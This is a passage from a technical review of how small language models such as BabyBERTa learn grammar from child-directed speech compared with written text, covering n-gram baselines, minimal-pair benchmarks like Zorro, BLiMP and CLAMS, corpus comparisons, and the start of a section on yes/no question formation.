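BabyBERTa averages 75.9% on these seven paradigms, only three points below its average for the whole test. The 60% cut-off is arbitrary, but a model that had learned only local word counts should have dropped to about 50%. So the gap between BabyBERTa and the five-grams is real and doesn't come only from paradigms where both do well.

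The cause of the gap is less certain, because a five-gram can fail for two reasons. The relevant words may be too far apart, or the particular combination may be missing from the training data. In "this happy pieces", the words that clash are only two places apart. The five-gram fails there because few of the combinations appear in its training data, while BabyBERTa can treat "happy" much like other adjectives. This is useful and children need to learn it too, but it involves word classes more than sentence structure.

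Subject-verb agreement across other nouns is a better test of structure. BabyBERTa scores 72.9% when a prepositional phrase separates the subject and verb and 64.9% when a relative clause does, while the five-gram model scores 50% and 51%. A model could still succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, because the first noun is always the subject in these templates. Beating the five-gram model therefore rules out shortcuts based on sequences of up to five words, but not longer-range ones.

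BLiMP has the same weakness. Four of its six paradigms for subject–verb agreement put the noun right next to the verb. On those four, the five-gram model trained on news text came close to the neural models, but it fell far below chance on the two with a distracting noun in between. The neural models also did worse on those two, by up to 20.5 points, so an average over all six overstates how well they handle agreement.

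### Sentences from the syntax literature

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset as an alternative to templates. Other researchers had compiled it to check linguists' judgements against those of ordinary speakers. It has 519 sentence types, 300 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight hand-written, plausible sentences with the same structure but different words.

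The dataset also has graded human ratings. In a task called magnitude estimation, people give each sentence a number for how acceptable it is compared with a reference sentence. Researchers convert each person's numbers to a common scale, where 0 is that person's average, and then take the mean across the 10 to 13 people who rated each sentence. "John tried to win" gets 1.45 and "John tried himself to win" gets −0.87.

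Graded ratings can show when a pair is a poor test. The dataset labels "Sarah counted the change accurately" as grammatical and "Sarah accurately counted the change" as ungrammatical, but people rate them 1.23 and 1.21. A model that scored the two about equally would match human judgments but have an even chance of being marked wrong.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and ran several models on them, including a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. All the models fell further below the human score than they did on BLiMP. The trigram model did about as well as the BabyBERTa models and came close to the RoBERTa trained on 10 million words. If success counts for more than failure, as Warstadt and Bowman hold, a trigram model is by this test as good a model of language acquisition as BabyBERTa.

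The comparison favours the trigram model in two ways. It learned from the British National Corpus, which has 100 million words, 20 times as many as AO-CHILDES, and written for or spoken mostly by adults. Many words in a syntax textbook would be new to a model trained on speech to toddlers. It also used a corrected score, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR). *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian test, describes the calculation, which can be written as

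SLOR(S) = [log P(S) − Σ log p(wᵢ)] / n,

where p(wᵢ) is the frequency of each word by itself and n is the number of words. The subtraction stops rare words from lowering the score, and the division does the same for length. The neural models had only their uncorrected masked scores. So the result is a warning against reading too much into BabyBERTa's accuracy, but it doesn't show that three-word sequences explain that accuracy.

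### When only the words change

If a judgement depends on structure, it should stay much the same across the eight versions of each sentence type, which differ only in their words. To test this, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues put the models' scores on a standard scale and measured how much they varied within each set of eight.

| Source of the judgements | Average variation within a set (standard deviations) |
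|---|---|
| People | 0.29 |
| Trigram model, uncorrected log-probability | 0.33 |
| BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia | 0.45 |
| Other neural models | 0.52–0.55 |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 0.60 |

The neural models vary one and a half to two times as much as people do, and the variation seems to grow with training and accuracy. Their average scores for each sentence type also correlate better with each other than with human ratings. The models trained on CHILDES correlate least with human ratings.

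The trigram model is the most human-like model in the table under one scoring formula and the least under the other, which shows how hard this measure is to interpret. Sentence length is probably the reason. Every added word lowers an uncorrected log-probability, so much of the difference between sentence types comes from their length, which hardly changes within a set of eight. A program that only counted words would therefore look almost perfectly consistent. SLOR removes most of the effect of length, so word choice accounts for more of what remains.

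Length could also explain why they found that BabyBERTa's scores correlate strongly with the trigram model's uncorrected scores and weakly with its SLOR scores, since any two models that add up log-probabilities will tend to give longer sentences lower scores. They suspect instead that BabyBERTa behaves like a trigram model.

Later work gives a reason to expect unstable scores even from a model with good grammar. According to *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), the probability of a sentence depends on its meaning as well as its grammar, so grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap in probability when they are about different things. A fair comparison needs minimal pairs, which hold the meaning nearly constant. In an earlier study by Lau and colleagues, described in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), model probabilities matched human ratings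 reasonably well only after a correction for length and word frequency. The best correlation was 0.53.

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) separated the effect of word frequency from that of grammar by regenerating all 67 BLiMP paradigms with common, rare and very rare words. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words, and the very rare ones 0.016 to 0.16 times. One rare-word pair contrasts "the jockeys antagonize this reformist" with the ungrammatical "the jockeys antagonize these reformist". In tests of seven large models without chat training, rarer words made sentences much less probable, but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare words.

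The losses were largest where a model has to know something about a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive or whether a noun refers to a woman. Accuracy on word endings, including agreement, held steady or rose slightly. A model's score for a sentence can therefore change a lot with the words while its preference between the two sentences in a pair stays the same. This makes variable scores on LI-Adger weaker evidence of unstable grammar. The same reasoning may not apply to BabyBERTa, though, because a model trained on only five million words has little chance to learn rare words.

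### Baselines in newer work

Simple baselines have since exposed a fault in the scoring software as well. *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM* (2025) tested random guessing, word frequencies, n-grams and neural networks on BLiMP. The word-frequency method did suspiciously well because the BabyLM Challenge's evaluation software could give full marks to a system that assigned both sentences in a pair the same score.

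Ties like this are common for a method that ignores word order. For example, BLiMP pairs "who should Derek hug after shocking Richard?" with "who should Derek hug Richard after shocking?", which contains the same words. The part-of-speech five-gram that scored 2% on the gender of reflexives, apparently because of ties, might have scored close to 100% under that software.

Huebner and colleagues had also included a word-frequency baseline in 2021, which chose the sentence with the more frequent words. It could identify pairs that a model might pass by preferring common words, but it ignored word order, so it could not test for shortcuts based on short word sequences, as a five-gram model can.

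Some newer benchmarks report n-gram scores from the start. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items such as "ever" in many languages. Its five-gram models average 63.2%, with most languages between 50% and 65%. The child-speech word model scored much higher, 79.4%, on Zorro's pairs with "only" and "even", so how well counting works probably depends on the design of the pairs as well as the phenomenon. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, a five-gram control did not reproduce the neural models' pattern of results across Zorro.

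In the same work, a GPT-2 model trained on 25,000 words of recorded family talk, one two-hundredth of BabyBERTa's corpus, scored 59.4% on Zorro, 11 points above an untrained copy. Its gains included 33.5 points on pronoun case and 26 on the local attractor test, but it did not improve on subject–verb or determiner–noun agreement. A score ten points above chance may therefore reflect a few familiar word patterns.

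### Checks before a score counts as grammar

Each of these checks applies to single paradigms, because an average can combine several solved by counting with several at chance.

1. Score an untrained copy of the model. Untrained GPT-2 models scored between 46% and 55% on Zorro, depending on their size and tokenizer, so the true starting point is not always 50%. Give half a point for a tie.
2. Train n-gram models on the same text, over words and over parts of speech. If either matches the model on a paradigm, that paradigm is no evidence for or against knowledge of structure.
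3. Write the simplest rule about word positions that solves the paradigm, then add pairs on which it gives the wrong answer. For subject–verb agreement, that means sentences where the first noun is not the subject.
4. Replace the content words with rarer ones. The score for each sentence may fall, but the preference within the pair should survive wherever the model has had a chance to learn the words.
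5. Repeat the scoring with corrections for length and word frequency. *BLiMP-RO* warns that these can change the results of minimal-pair tests.
6. Ask native speakers about the actual test items. For *BLiMP-RO*, between 50 and 56 people judged every one. This would catch pairs like BLiMP's "that dancer wouldn't aggravate herself" and "that dancer wouldn't aggravate himself", which are both grammatical.

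## Comparing child-directed speech with other training text

After training on five million words of speech to children, BabyBERTa scores higher than five-gram counts on Zorro. To test whether the same network could learn as much from other English text, Huebner and colleagues also trained it on news and on Wikipedia. It did better with child-directed speech than with Wikipedia, but later comparisons have had mixed results.

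### Speech, simplified news and Wikipedia

The news corpus, AO-Newsela, contains 1,911 articles, each of which professional writers rewrote in four or five simpler versions for schoolchildren at different reading levels. It is a middle case because it is written text, but for children. The Wikipedia corpus is a random sample of articles. Huebner and colleagues trained ten models on each corpus and tested them on Zorro with holistic scoring.

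| | AO-CHILDES | Simplified news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 723,524 | 442,571 | 525,917 |
| Words per sentence | 6.4 | 16.0 | 24.8 |
| Share of questions | 42% | 1% | under 0.5% |
| Words in the corpus | 4.6 million | 7.1 million | 13.0 million |
| Words processed in training | 27 million | 66 million | 103 million |
| Average Zorro score | 77.2 | 79.0 | 73.0 |

The two rows of word totals are calculated from the published sentence counts and lengths. Every model processed 4.16 million sentences (260,000 steps of 16 sentences each), which is about 27 million words of AO-CHILDES or, at 24.77 words per sentence, 103 million words of Wikipedia. Huebner and colleagues matched the number of steps because each BabyBERTa input is one sentence, and they acknowledge that the Wikipedia models processed far more words.

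The Wikipedia models scored four points lower even though they were trained on almost four times as many words. Even a network this small could use the extra words, since models trained on three Wikipedia samples together reached 78.9%. Per word, child-directed speech therefore did better in this experiment than the four-point gap suggests.

The best corpus, however, was the simplified news, which is written text. Huebner and colleagues conclude that short sentences and text written for teaching can be more useful than text for adults, but they call the evidence preliminary. On BLiMP, which uses adult vocabulary, the models trained on news and on Wikipedia each scored about three points higher than the one trained on AO-CHILDES.

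### How much of the advantage comes from questions

Huebner and colleagues noticed that the Wikipedia models fell well behind on paradigms involving questions, which encyclopedia articles almost never contain. In a later replication, Padovani and colleagues trained causal and masked models on AO-CHILDES and on a Wikipedia sample of the same size, about 4.3 million words. They trained each model three times and published its average score on every Zorro paradigm, which makes it possible to measure how much the question paradigms matter.

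Six of Zorro's 23 paradigms clearly consist of questions: two on subject–verb agreement, two on island effects, one on local attractors and one on "ever" in questions. The averages below are given separately for these six and the other 17.

| Zorro paradigms | Causal, CHILDES | Causal, Wikipedia | Masked, CHILDES | Masked, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six with questions | 75.5 | 45.7 | 57.1 | 50.1 |
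| Other 17 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| All 23 | 76.1 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.2 |

The causal model trained on CHILDES leads by seven points overall, but the whole lead comes from the questions. On the other 17 paradigms, Wikipedia is one point ahead. For the masked models, Wikipedia's lead on the other paradigms is large enough to cancel out its deficit on questions. (The preprint describes the masked CHILDES model as slightly ahead on Zorro, but its table puts that model slightly behind.)

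Some of the Wikipedia models' scores on questions are far below chance. On pairs like "would william ever keep the movie?" and "william would ever keep the movie?", the causal model chose correctly 7.8% of the time and the masked model 2.2%. These models have probably learned that the subject comes before the auxiliary verb, as it does in nearly every Wikipedia sentence, so they choose the version with that word order.

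Padovani and colleagues found that questions make up 39.8% of the English CHILDES sentences and 0.07% of the Wikipedia sentences, or roughly 280,000 questions against 120. This gives child-directed speech a real advantage, since a learner of English has to master questions. But the advantage comes from the number of questions in the speech and may have nothing to do with its simplicity or repetition.

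A model may be able to learn the syntax of questions from a corpus that contains few of them. Only about 1% of the sentences in the simplified news, a few thousand, are questions, yet Huebner and colleagues report that both the news models and the speech models did better on question paradigms than the Wikipedia models. News articles also quote people talking, and the simplified versions repeat each story in different words, so the number of questions may not be the only reason the news models did better.

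### Training order and mixed corpora

Huebner and colleagues also tested whether training on child-directed speech prepares a model for harder text. They trained models on two corpora in sequence, in both orders.

| First corpus | Second corpus | Zorro score |
|---|---|---|
| AO-CHILDES | Simplified news | 80.3 |
| Simplified news | AO-CHILDES | 74.3 |
| Wikipedia | Simplified news | 77.8 |
| Simplified news | Wikipedia | 78.4 |

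They interpret the six-point difference between the first two rows as scaffolding, meaning that early experience with simple speech makes later learning easier. The models might instead have benefited from finishing their training on news text, whatever came before it. The Wikipedia models are evidence against this, because the order of their training data made no significant difference.

Finishing on AO-CHILDES may also do harm, which would explain the same results. Among the models that finished on news, those that started with speech scored 2.5 points higher than those that started with Wikipedia. Among the models that started with news, those that finished on speech scored 4.1 points lower than those that finished on Wikipedia. Ending with speech therefore seems to hurt more than starting with it helps. Neural networks often lose some of what they learned when training moves on to different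 material, and six-word sentences give a model little practice with longer constructions.

Later work has found smaller effects of order. Opper and colleagues found that training on data ordered from simple to complex gave a BLiMP score 2.2 points higher than the reverse order, and Feng and colleagues found no benefit from presenting CHILDES in order of the children's age.

Mixing the corpora worked better than training on them in any sequence. BabyBERTa scored 83.8% after training on AO-CHILDES, simplified news and Wikipedia together, compared with 78.9% for three Wikipedia samples. Huebner and colleagues call the two collections matched in size. They have roughly the same number of sentences, but the mixture had only about 25 million words, compared with 39 million for Wikipedia. The mixture also contained about 300,000 questions, so this result doesn't separate the benefit of variety from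 the benefit of having any questions.

The score of 83.8% is also higher than RoBERTa-base's 81.0%, but holistic scoring puts RoBERTa-base at a disadvantage. Under masked scoring, RoBERTa-base reaches 90.2%.

### Five kinds of text at 29 million words

In 2024, Feng and colleagues compared more kinds of text, using about 29 million words of each. They trained two models with about 125 million parameters each, RoBERTa and the causal model GPT-2. Their Wikipedia corpus included articles from Simple English Wikipedia, which has shorter sentences and easier words. They also had GPT-4 write TinyDialogues, a corpus of conversations with imaginary children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15.

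| Training text | GPT-2 on Zorro | RoBERTa on Zorro |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3 | 58.4 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2 | 60.8 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0 | 62.6 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9 | 59.4 |

GPT-2 scores equally well when trained on CHILDES or Wikipedia. It scores highest when trained on the BabyLM mixture of speech, books and Wikipedia, and second highest when trained on subtitles. Subtitles are full of dialogue, but none of it is addressed to children, so a model can get the benefits of conversation without child-directed speech.

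RoBERTa's scores are harder to interpret. It scored 18 to 20 points higher when trained on synthetic conversations than on most other texts, but this may have more to do with how the text was divided into inputs than with the language itself. Feng and colleagues gave RoBERTa each synthetic conversation as a separate input but cut the other corpora into blocks of 512 tokens. Huebner and colleagues had found that BabyBERTa learns best from one complete sentence at a time, so masked models may be sensitive to such choices.

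Feng and colleagues also shuffled the utterances within each CHILDES conversation. This lowered GPT-2's Zorro score by one point and RoBERTa's by 2.4, even though Zorro tests single sentences. Shuffling the synthetic conversations in TinyDialogues made little difference. Feng and colleagues suggest that CHILDES utterances depend more on their neighbours because they are shorter, at about four words compared with 13 in TinyDialogues. BabyBERTa processes each utterance separately, so it can't use any information from the neighbouring ones.

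Feng and colleagues conclude that children learn so efficiently because of how they learn, not because their input is unusually good. The results support this only for transcripts. Children might still depend on the rhythm of an adult's voice or the timing of a reply, which transcripts leave out.

Padovani and colleagues count the study as evidence against child-directed speech, while Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, list it among the studies in favour. Neither description fits the GPT-2 result in the comparison with Wikipedia, which was a tie.

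### Three languages and a test with controlled word frequencies

Padovani and colleagues' full comparison covered English, French and German. The version published at EMNLP in November 2025 describes the aim as testing whether training on child-directed speech can give better results than training on an equal amount of adult text, across languages, model types and tests. The preprint instead gave the starting point as BabyBERTa's near tie with a model trained on far more text. Both versions conclude that the benefits of child-directed speech are inconsistent and that models trained on Wikipedia do better in most cases.

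Models trained on child-directed speech and models trained on Wikipedia scored the same on BLiMP, at 61% for causal models and 59% for masked ones. Wikipedia's advantage was clearest on CLAMS, a test of subject–verb agreement in several languages that Mueller and colleagues published in 2020. Its seven sentence types range from "the pilot smiles" to sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb.

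This result contradicts earlier work by Salhan and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that CHILDES beat Wikipedia in French, German, Chinese and Japanese. One possible cause was vocabulary, because CLAMS includes words that are much more common in one corpus than in the other. For example, "author" occurs twice in the English CHILDES data and 673 times in the Wikipedia sample. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new test, FIT-CLAMS (FIT is short for frequency-informed testing).

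They began with the words that occur in both corpora, which left 14,809 for English. From these they kept nouns for people and animals and present-tense verbs, but only if both the singular and plural forms occurred. They then sorted the words into ten frequency bands, on a logarithmic scale because a few words are extremely common and most are rare. For English, they chose ten nouns and ten verbs to span the frequency range in CHILDES, and another ten of each to span the range in Wikipedia. They put each set of words into the seven CLAMS sentence types, which produced 16,400 English pairs.

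Every model was scored on both halves of the test. If a model's advantage came only from familiar vocabulary, it should have disappeared on the half that used the other corpus's vocabulary. The scores below are for causal models.

| Test | Training text | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLAMS | CHILDES | 60 | 64 | 69 |
| Original CLAMS | Wikipedia | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| FIT-CLAMS, words chosen from CHILDES | CHILDES | 63 | 78 | 73 |
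| FIT-CLAMS, words chosen from CHILDES | Wikipedia | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| FIT-CLAMS, words chosen from Wikipedia | CHILDES | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| FIT-CLAMS, words chosen from Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75 | 88 | 82 |

The Wikipedia models outscore the CHILDES models by eight to 21 points in all three languages, both on test words chosen from Wikipedia and on those chosen from CHILDES. In English, they lead by nine points even on the CHILDES words. Vocabulary does matter, though, since the French CHILDES model scores 11 points higher on words chosen from CHILDES than on words chosen from Wikipedia.

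The method chooses test words across a range of frequencies, but it doesn't make each word equally common in both corpora. "Resident", one of the rare nouns chosen from CHILDES, occurs 6 times there and 304 times in the Wikipedia sample. The test has thousands of pairs, but each half uses at most ten subject nouns and ten main verbs per language. These limitations make the exact size of the gap less reliable, but they hardly explain why it is always in the same direction.

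Padovani and colleagues also measured how closely each model's preferences on the simplest sentences followed word frequency. Models that followed it more closely tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They nevertheless present it as a general tendency on their conference poster, which is more than the result supports.

It is unclear why models learn agreement so poorly from speech to children. Padovani and colleagues point out that adults sometimes use a bare verb with children where the grammar calls for an ending, and that this might make agreement harder to learn. Questions may also contribute, because in "where does the bird go?" the auxiliary carries the agreement and the main verb stays bare. Sentence length probably matters too, because six-word sentences seldom have room for a phrase between the subject and the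 verb. On Zorro pairs with such a phrase, like "the brother by the lion is red", the causal CHILDES model scored 54.6% and the Wikipedia model 83.1%.

### BabyBERTa in English and French

Binyamin and Sulem (2026) found the opposite on the original CLAMS test. In *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, they trained BabyBERTa on 2.5 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia, in English and in French, and the CHILDES model scored higher in both languages. The next table compares their scores with those of Padovani and colleagues' masked models.

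| Training text | Study | English CLAMS | French CLAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Binyamin and Sulem | 58.8 | 59.5 |
| CHILDES | Padovani and colleagues | 57 | 59 |
| Wikipedia | Binyamin and Sulem | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| Wikipedia | Padovani and colleagues | 63 | 69 |

The two studies report similar results for models trained on child-directed speech and differ only for those trained on Wikipedia, where Binyamin and Sulem's models are at chance. Corpus size can't explain the difference in French, because Padovani and colleagues used slightly less text, 2.3 million words. BabyBERTa's small network probably isn't the reason either, because a RoBERTa that Binyamin and Sulem trained on the same Wikipedia text scored only 52.7% in English and 53.2% in French.

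Scoring may explain part of the difference, because Binyamin and Sulem used the original form of masked scoring, which is unreliable when the tokenizer splits words, and Padovani and colleagues used the corrected form. Differences in training may explain more. Padovani and colleagues' models reached 69% accuracy after training on 2.3 million words of French Wikipedia, so that much text contains enough information for that score. Binyamin and Sulem's result is therefore better evidence about their training or scoring than about what models can learn from Wikipedia.

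Binyamin and Sulem also trained models on English and French together, with 1.25 million words of each, and the order reversed. On English CLAMS, the bilingual Wikipedia model scored 63.1% and the bilingual CHILDES model 53.9%. They suggest that Wikipedia's uniform style makes grammar easier to transfer between languages. But this would mean that replacing half of a model's English text with French raised its score by 13 points. With a larger bilingual Wikipedia corpus, the score fell back to 50.1%, so the gain looks more like instability than a benefit of bilingual training.

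Training on Wikipedia gave clearly better results on tests of meaning than training on child-directed speech. After further training on reading-comprehension questions, the English Wikipedia model scored 45.6 out of 100 and the CHILDES model 23.4. The passages for those questions come from Wikipedia, which helps the Wikipedia model, but it also did better at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, by 61.7% to 55.7%. Training on both kinds of text, in either order, gave much better results on these tasks than training on speech alone.

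### One child's input or many

AO-CHILDES combines speech from hundreds of adults, whereas a child mostly hears the same few people. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) trained models on what individual children heard. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* reports that Qin and colleagues used three single-child corpora of about 200,000 tokens, each about a twentieth the size of AO-CHILDES. Bunzeck and Zarrieß list the study among those that found an advantage for child-directed speech over conventional text.

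In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), Steven Feng and Michael Frank used recordings from cameras that 18 children wore at home. Sixteen of the children had enough recorded speech for a 100,000-word corpus, and Feng and Frank trained nine small GPT-2 models on each child's data. They then measured how well each model predicted new speech from every child's home.

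The models were much better at predicting speech from the home they had learned from. The advantage was 0.77 bits per word, so a model gave the words about 1.7 times the probability on average. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of tested words that did not occur in the model's own training text, which probably include names and household terms. On Zorro, the differences between children were small compared with the variation between samples and training runs, so no child's home stood out as a better source of grammar.

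Feng and Frank next kept the corpus at 100,000 words but drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Models trained on data from more children were better at predicting speech pooled from all the homes. The fitted trend showed that going from one child to 18 improved prediction by about 0.36 bits per word. Zorro scores rose by only 0.6 points, with a margin of error from -0.8 to 2.0. With 250,000 words, the estimated gain on Zorro was 1.7 points, which was not significant on the main measure but was significant after a correction for sentence length. Data from more children may therefore help slightly with grammar, and Feng and Frank do not rule this out.

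Adding speech from another family brings in new names and topics, but families talk to their children in much the same way. The news and Wikipedia text in Huebner and colleagues' mixture adds sentence types that are rare in any home. This may be why mixing sources raised Zorro scores much more than mixing families did.

For ten of the children, Feng and Frank also removed the child's own utterances from the training text and compared the effect with that of removing the same amount of speech at random. The models became worse at predicting conversations, but their Zorro scores hardly changed, at 57.9% and 58.0%. The dispute over whether to include children's utterances therefore matters little for grammar scores at this scale.

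The age of the listener matters more as the corpus grows. Feng and Frank compared synthetic conversations for two-year-olds with a mixture for children aged two, five and ten. At 200,000 and 400,000 words, the larger of their two models scored 1.5 to 2.2 points lower on Zorro when trained on the mixture. At 3.2 million words and above, it scored three to five points higher with the mixture. Very simple speech may therefore be good training text for the first few hundred thousand words but limiting after that, although this evidence comes from synthetic conversations.

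### Completing sentences instead of judging them

All the grammar tests so far ask a model to choose between two finished sentences. Bunzeck and Zarrieß argue that this doesn't measure what child-directed speech is good for. On usage-based theories of language acquisition, children start with frames, which are frequent word sequences with an open slot, such as "more ___" or "give me the ___". Children use frames to say useful things long before they have a full grammar. Speech to children is full of frames, so a model trained on it should be good at completing them.

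To test this, Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained causal models on five corpora of 10 million words each, then had each model complete 100 sentence openings three times. Half the openings came from what children said in CHILDES, such as "I like to play with my", and half from educational web pages, such as "It is interesting to note that". They excluded openings that were frequent in the training text so that the models couldn't rely on memorised continuations. A separate language model judged whether each completed sentence was acceptable, and its judgements agreed well with those of experts on a sample.

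| Training text | Child-speech openings | Web openings | BLiMP | Zorro | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 92.8 | 44.1 | 63.7 | 73.8 | 58.6 |
| TinyDialogues | 91.4 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 68.8 | 57.4 |
| BabyLM mixture | 80.9 | 37.5 | 67.4 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Web text, sentences of up to six words | 59.9 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 52.9 |
| Web text | 44.1 | 21.1 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 91.0 |

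The first two columns of scores give the percentage of acceptable completions, and the last three give accuracy on minimal pairs. The CHILDES model completed 92.8% of the child-speech openings acceptably, compared with 44.1% for the web-text model, but the web-text model did better on all three grammar tests. Its lead was largest on MultiBLiMP, which tests agreement in pairs derived from real sentences. This fits Padovani and colleagues' finding that written text is better for learning agreement.

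The CHILDES model also learned to complete sentences much sooner. After a tenth of the training, it continued "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the web-text model produced "be a few of the world". The web-text model began to write acceptable sentences only after a full pass through its data.

Shorter completions give the CHILDES model an advantage because they offer fewer chances for error. Its completions were roughly 5 to 10 words long, while the web-text model's were 15 to 20. But length alone does not seem to explain the gap. If every word had the same independent chance of introducing an error, making the CHILDES model's completions four times as long would reduce its score from 92.8% to about 74%, still far above the web-text model's 44.1%. The model trained on short web sentences also wrote short completions, but it scored only 59.9%.

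Style is a more serious concern with the child-speech openings, because they resemble the CHILDES model's training text. But the CHILDES model was also ahead on the web openings, 44.1% to 21.1%, even though these should have favoured the web-text model. Vocabulary may partly explain this. The short web sentences contain 341,476 different words and the synthetic conversations 25,104, so a model trained on the web text has fewer chances to learn how each word is used. Bunzeck and Zarrieß acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of style, vocabulary and frames.

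They describe their result as a split between production and comprehension. "Comprehension" is too strong a term, since a model can score one sentence above another without understanding either. Producing acceptable sentences is also an easy test, because a model can pass it with a small set of safe words. Still, the result shows that minimal pairs can rank two training corpora in the opposite order from a test of the models' own sentences.

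### Where the comparisons conflict

The table lists the main grammar scores for English. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the models and scoring methods differ between rows.

| Study | Model | Words per corpus | Test | Speech to children | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huebner and colleagues | masked | 4.6 and 13.0 million | Zorro | 77.2 | 73.0 |
| Padovani and colleagues | masked | 4.3 million | Zorro | 66 | 67 |
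| Padovani and colleagues | causal | 4.3 million | Zorro | 76 | 69 |
| Bunzeck and Zarrieß | causal | 10 million | Zorro | 73.8 | 76.6 |
| Feng and colleagues | causal | 29 million | Zorro | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| Padovani and colleagues | causal | 4.3 million | CLAMS | 60 | 71 |
| Binyamin and Sulem | masked | 2.5 million | CLAMS | 58.8 | 50.3 |

Results differ mainly because of what the tests contain. Padovani and colleagues found that causal models trained on child-directed speech scored seven points higher than the same models trained on other text on Zorro, but 11 points lower on CLAMS. Zorro has many questions, while CLAMS consists of statements that test agreement. Which training text does better overall therefore depends on how many questions and agreement statements a test includes.

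Corpus size may matter for the same reason. Among the causal models, training on speech gives the higher Zorro score only in the smallest comparison. A larger sample of written text contains more questions, and a few thousand may be enough. But the written text also differs between studies. Bunzeck and Zarrieß used web pages, and Feng and colleagues included Simple English Wikipedia.

The choice of test vocabulary affects the size of the gaps between models more than which models score higher. On FIT-CLAMS, it changed some scores by as much as 11 points, but models trained on Wikipedia scored higher with both sets of words.

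The advantage of child-directed speech on questions also depends on the type of model, at least in Padovani and colleagues' results, where it is 30 points for causal models and seven for masked ones. The scores for masked models warrant some caution, because the released BabyBERTa models also scored well below their published results when tested with the same software.

The choice between matching corpora by words and by training steps can't explain why Huebner and colleagues found an advantage for child-directed speech. Their method gave Wikipedia almost four times as many words as the speech corpus, which should have helped Wikipedia. Matching by words, as Padovani and colleagues did, leaves Wikipedia with only about a quarter as many sentences as the speech corpus. Neither method is neutral, so a fair report would give both word and sentence counts.

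Some findings recur despite these differences. Models learn questions well from child-directed speech and generally learn agreement better from written text, although Binyamin and Sulem's single-language models are an exception on agreement. Mixed corpora do well in almost every case. They produced the best Zorro scores in Huebner and colleagues' experiments, Feng and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, and Bunzeck and Zarrieß's comparison. Binyamin and Sulem's BabyBERTa also scored about three points higher on CLAMS in each language when trained on 10 million words from mixed sources than on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

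It is uncertain whether the simplicity of child-directed speech helps a model beyond the effect of the questions it contains. A study could test this by adding a few thousand questions to a Wikipedia corpus, removing most of the questions from AO-CHILDES, and training the same model on each altered corpus. None of these studies did so.

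## Testing rules that the input rarely shows

BabyBERTa's average of about 80% on Zorro comes mostly from constructions that are common in speech to children. A model can learn each of these separately, so a good average is weak evidence of how it will handle a kind of sentence that was missing from its training text. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about such sentences. To test a model on them, researchers look for two rules that both fit the training text, then use sentences for which the rules give different results.

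### How children form yes/no questions

The standard test case is the yes/no question, where the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary. Both rules produce the same question when the main auxiliary comes first, as it does in short sentences and in longer ones with the relative clause at the end, such as "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait". They produce different questions only when the relative clause is inside the subject, as in "the boy who has talked can read". Yang and colleagues searched a corpus of 100 million words for questions of this kind, using a filter that deliberately caught too many, and the filter matched 0.22% of the sentences.

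The classic evidence about children comes from an experiment that Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama published in 1987. They had 30 children aged three to five ask questions of a doll of Jabba the Hutt, a *Star Wars* character. A typical prompt was "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The part after "if" has the word order of a statement, so the child can't just repeat it and has to work out which "is" belongs at the front.

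The younger children, aged up to four years and seven months, got 38% of the questions right, and the older ones got 80%. Many children mistakenly said things like "is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", with an extra "is" at the front and nothing removed. They did not say "is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which is what the linear rule would produce.

A weakness of the design is that both auxiliaries in the prompt are "is", so the extra "is" could be a copy of either. A later experiment by Ben Ambridge and colleagues (2008) did find occasional errors that fit the linear rule. There is therefore strong evidence that children rarely pull an auxiliary out of a relative clause, but weaker evidence that a three-year-old already has the full adult rule.

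### Networks trained only on speech to children

For *How poor is the stimulus?*, Aditya Yedetore, Tal Linzen and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the North American part of CHILDES. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. Neither design has a built-in preference for hierarchical rules. The researchers excluded the children's own utterances and used 90% of the remaining 9.6 million words for training. They trained ten copies of each network to predict the next word.

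The networks learned the material well by ordinary standards. They predicted unseen CHILDES text better than a five-gram model did, and on Zorro most copies scored above 90% on many of the phenomena. Zorro has no questions with a relative clause in the subject, so Yedetore and colleagues wrote their own. From each statement they made six questions by moving one of the two auxiliaries to the front and deleting the first, the main one or neither. For "the dog who has seen a boy did try", the six are:

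| Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary deleted | Resulting question |
|---|---|---|
| first | first | has the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| first | main | has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| first | neither | has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
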